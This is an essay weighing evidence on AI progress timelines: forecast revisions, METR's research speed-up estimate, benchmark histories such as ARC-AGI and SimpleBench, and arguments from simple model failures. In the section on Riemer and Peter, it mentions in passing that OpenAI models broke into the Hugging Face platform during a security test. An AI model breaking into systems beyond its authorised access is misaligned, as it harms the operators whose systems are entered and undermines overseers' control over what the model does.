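The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then gave medians for the same milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

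Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

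Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
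| Extending self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so an error in either could shift the dates in several rows at once. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They also say that self-reports may be too optimistic and that they don't yet know why their earlier model was wrong.

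A surprising result should change a forecast only as much as its reliability justifies. Suppose someone fully trusts the earlier model and gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times. METR's findings would raise that to 50% only if they were 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as without one. If they were only five times as likely, the probability would rise to 17%. Lifland and colleagues may be right to distrust their old model, but that makes their new forecast depend more on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

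In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their views too quickly. He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report can't show whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field. He also distrusts the high productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. The trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers said they would accept imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

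Others also revised their views because of the same METR report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These revisions show that people found the report persuasive, but they add little independent evidence that it is right.

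### Whether past caution is a reason to expect faster progress

If forecasters have usually been too slow, it is tempting to take today's forecasts and bring every date forward. The record gives less support for this than a list of misses suggests, partly because the misses have common causes. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all depend on the same models, so reasoning models could push all of them above expectations at once. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

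*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2. Todd's list may therefore contain one large surprise rather than many separate ones.

Eighteen months is also a short period, and almost all of it falls within the faster trend. Over longer periods, the record is mixed. Six years after a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall expectations of progress "just right". But a separate post on Planned Obsolescence found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

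The result also depends on who answers and what they are asked. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
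| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated it on Cybench and was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which Todd later got very wrong. Its accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced o3's results and about 10 points too high afterwards, and these errors largely cancelled out.

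The group's benchmark forecasts were also more accurate than its forecasts of AI's wider effects. It expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters didn't have as much good data on these effects to extrapolate from. A forecaster who makes every predicted date earlier because benchmark scores rose quickly could therefore be badly wrong about jobs or public opinion.

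Correcting forecasts for past caution also makes sense only if forecasters are still too cautious. Todd says he had fixed this mistake by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project has already moved its dates earlier in response to the recent acceleration. Moving them again for the same reason would count the acceleration twice. Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts also suggest that it is easy to overcorrect. Cotra's first forecast was too low and the revision now looks too high, while Greenblatt's expectations were too high in early 2025 and too low by August.

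Starting from the recent trend works better than adding a correction. Extending METR's trend since 2023 would have given 37 hours for November 2026, close to the reported 40, but nobody could have known in January that it would be more accurate than the trends since 2019 or 2024. Forecasts from those three trends ranged from 19 to 90 hours after only one year, and a forecast range has to be at least that wide to reflect the uncertainty.

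## Whether simple failures count against expecting progress

People who don't follow forecasts often judge AI's prospects by its silliest mistakes. Some infer from a failure at a child's task that progress will stall:

1. An AI system fails at something any child can do.
2. A generally competent system would not fail at it.
3. So the system lacks general competence.
4. More of the same training will not supply what is missing.
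5. So systems built this way will not become generally competent.

Call this the argument from failure. The opposing argument, from past fixes, is shorter:

1. Earlier models failed at simple tasks, and later models stopped failing at them.
2. Today's simple failures are of the same kind.
3. So later models will stop failing at these tasks too.

The first three steps of the argument from failure are about the present level of AI, and they are reasonable if the system fails consistently. The prediction depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from the others, because we can't tell what would fix a failure without evidence about its cause.

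The argument from past fixes needs the same evidence. Without it, calling two failures "the same kind" may only mean that both are embarrassing. Developers can also train a model on a famous mistake until the mistake goes away, without fixing the underlying weakness. A score history is therefore most useful when it comes with some explanation of what raised the score.

### Counting letters

Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) describe the usual explanation, which is that a model receives text as tokens and has to learn from its training data how each token is spelled. GPT-4's vocabulary uses 22 tokens for 16 ways of writing "strawberry" with various capitals, spaces and punctuation marks. A child counting the Rs has an easier task because the child can see the letters.

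Rabe and colleagues tested this explanation by adding spelling information to the tokens of a small model. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and it got "strawberry" right. But it still could not spell any word backwards, so the lack of spelling information was only part of the problem.

The published scores come from different tests, so they can't be plotted as a single curve. In *CharBench* (2025), GPT-4o averaged 70.7% on four letter-level tasks, and the average for all models was 50.3%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small open models scored close to the 33% that random guessing would give, and some of them answered "1" to nearly everything.

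In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues reported that many models had improved on the famous question but that recent ones still made mistakes on small variants of it. Either targeted training or the answer's frequent appearance online would produce this pattern. The best models of late 2026 are nearly perfect on the symbolic tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, which suggests broader improvement, though those tasks cover much more than letters.

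### School arithmetic and Apple's puzzles

Two studies by Apple researchers support step 4 more directly, because they propose a cause that more training might not remove. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 school word problems from GSM8K and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The reasoning needed stayed the same, but 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems than on typical altered ones.

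The researchers also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He picked 190 in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this cut the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%, and the accuracy of the stronger o1-preview also fell significantly. Worked examples didn't reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

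The evidence from altered names and numbers later turned out to be weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. A model can make arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers and still understand the logic of a problem.

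The retest didn't include problems with irrelevant details, so the kiwi result still holds for the 2024 models. It also left out OpenAI's models and included no newer models from any company. Neither study can show whether a 2026 model would still subtract the kiwis.

Apple's other study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used four puzzles that researchers can make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

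Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps and manipulating symbols. They cite *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, argued that networks trained on examples don't reliably learn general rules.

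A sharp collapse can result from rare errors accumulating. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake, its success rate falls steeply as the tower grows, because taller towers take more moves.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote according to its acknowledgements, adds that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the test confused a limit on output with a limit on reasoning. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000.

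These objections explain the largest puzzles better than the small ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower, but it went wrong around the fourth move of river crossings, including one that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings with more people are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. This explanation fits the view that models rely on familiar patterns, but it also implies that more varied training would help, contrary to step 4.

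Both papers date from June 2025, so they can't show how later models do on these puzzles. Anyone who repeats the test should report scores with and without tools, since an agent that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a short program.

### SimpleBench and the ARC-AGI series

Several tests that researchers built to be easier for people than for AI have longer score histories.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
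|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 81.9% (Claude Fable) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) | 87.5% (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest winner | 24.0% (2025) | 91.3% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.4% (GPT-5.5) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

SimpleBench has questions about space, time and social situations, as well as trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the top model scored 1.8 points lower. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* lists 213 questions, so the standard error of the model's score is about 2.6 points, and the gap is too small to show that people are still ahead. Yet the conclusion on the benchmark's website about the limits of "approximate reasoning retrieval" is the same as when the gap was 42 points. The website doesn't separate general improvement from targeted training, so it's unclear why models' scores rose.

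The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began, use unfamiliar puzzles so that memorised knowledge helps little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's GPT models took four years to go from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 (GPT-3, 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The gain came partly from a new kind of model and partly from training on the test's public examples, and the higher score was very expensive to achieve.

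The ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table come from systems that teams built specifically for a contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. Such scores show what skilled engineers can get from current models, which may be much more than an ordinary user gets. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people than its reputation suggests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the leaderboard should list the human score as about 53% rather than 100%.

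ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly why models fail, because testers ran the same models in different harnesses. The test consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI's researchers looked at how it had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually cut off its earliest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

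Later models show even larger effects.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness therefore caused a large share of the early failures. But the scores of 0.4% and 81.2% both come from the standard harness, so the models themselves improved greatly between spring and late 2026. The testers keep the scored games private, but the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from training on similar games.

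### What critics and optimists can still claim

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think today's AI lacks the basic ability to learn from experience. In Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), they point out that a language model's parameters are fixed by the time anyone uses it. They give the example of OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The models were identical before and after, so they had learned nothing from the break-in, whereas a child can learn from a mistake the same day.

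They are right about the parameters, but a system can also learn by keeping notes. In Frieder's system, agents wrote down the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, and used these notes later in the game. The system was not trained on the test games. But this kind of learning lasts only as long as the notes do, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the standard harness showed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more cautious case, which doesn't require any gap to be permanent. In their blog post on the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues suspect that progress has been slow in many respects besides reliability. They leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve everything together, or whether reliability, adaptability and originality will each need "painstaking work". On this view, step 4 should say that more of the same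 training *may* not be enough. That claim is much easier to defend, and it fits the finding that agents remain poor at telling which of their own answers are wrong.

Optimists can point to failures that experts expected to last but that didn't. ARC Prize predicted that even when AI systems could finish the ARC-AGI-3 games, they would need many more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's settings, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is better evidence than the strawberry question, because ARC Prize designed the test to expose a deep weakness and keeps some of its games private. But ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

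Critics might reply that researchers always find another simple failure. Researchers will probably keep finding them for a long time, even if models improve enormously. Suppose people ask a system a billion simple questions a day and it fails on one in a thousand, or a million a day. If its failure rate fell by a factor of a thousand, it would still fail a thousand times a day, and people would still have new examples to post on social media.

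It would be more informative to measure how hard new failures are to find. In this example, a tester would need to try about a thousand questions to find a failure before the improvement and about a million after it. If testers kept finding new failures as easily as before, that would suggest developers had fixed only the famous cases. Past fixes therefore give good reason to expect any particular well-known failure to disappear, but little reason to expect a system with no simple failures.

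### How one weak skill limits a whole job

A simple failure can matter a lot at work even while average ability is rising fast. Suppose a job has five steps, each needing a different skill, and all five must go right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of completing the job is the five success rates multiplied together.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four skills | 70% | 99% | 99% |
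| Fifth skill | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Average of the five skills | 58% | 81% | 98% |
| Whole job | 2% | 10% | 91% |

In the second year, average ability rises by 23 points, but the system still fails at nine jobs in ten. In the third year, the average rises by less, yet the system goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable because its worst skill has improved. An employer who judged progress by finished jobs would have had little reason to expect this. Someone watching the average would have seen progress all along, but couldn't have said when the system would become dependable.

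GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a real example of such a jump. At its low effort setting, the model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with its developer's settings. It already had the other abilities it needed to play the games, but losing its earlier reasoning held it back in the standard harness.

A job may have more than one weak step. If two of the five skills were at 10% and the rest at 99%, improving one of the weak skills to 95% would raise the success rate only from 1% to 9%. The jump would come when the other weak skill improved too. Different jobs also have different weak steps, so even if each job changed suddenly, the whole economy could change gradually.

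People can often get some of the benefit earlier by doing the weak step themselves. In the second year of the example, a worker who took over the fifth step could rely on the system to get the other four right 96% of the time. This works only if the worker knows which step is weak, and it saves little if that step takes up most of the day.

Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for employees. The weakest-link argument could explain this, but so could the models being slightly too weak at everything. An employer could test which explanation is right by recording the step at which each attempt fails. If most attempts fail at the same step, one improvement could make the system useful quite suddenly, while failures spread evenly over every step would suggest slower gains.
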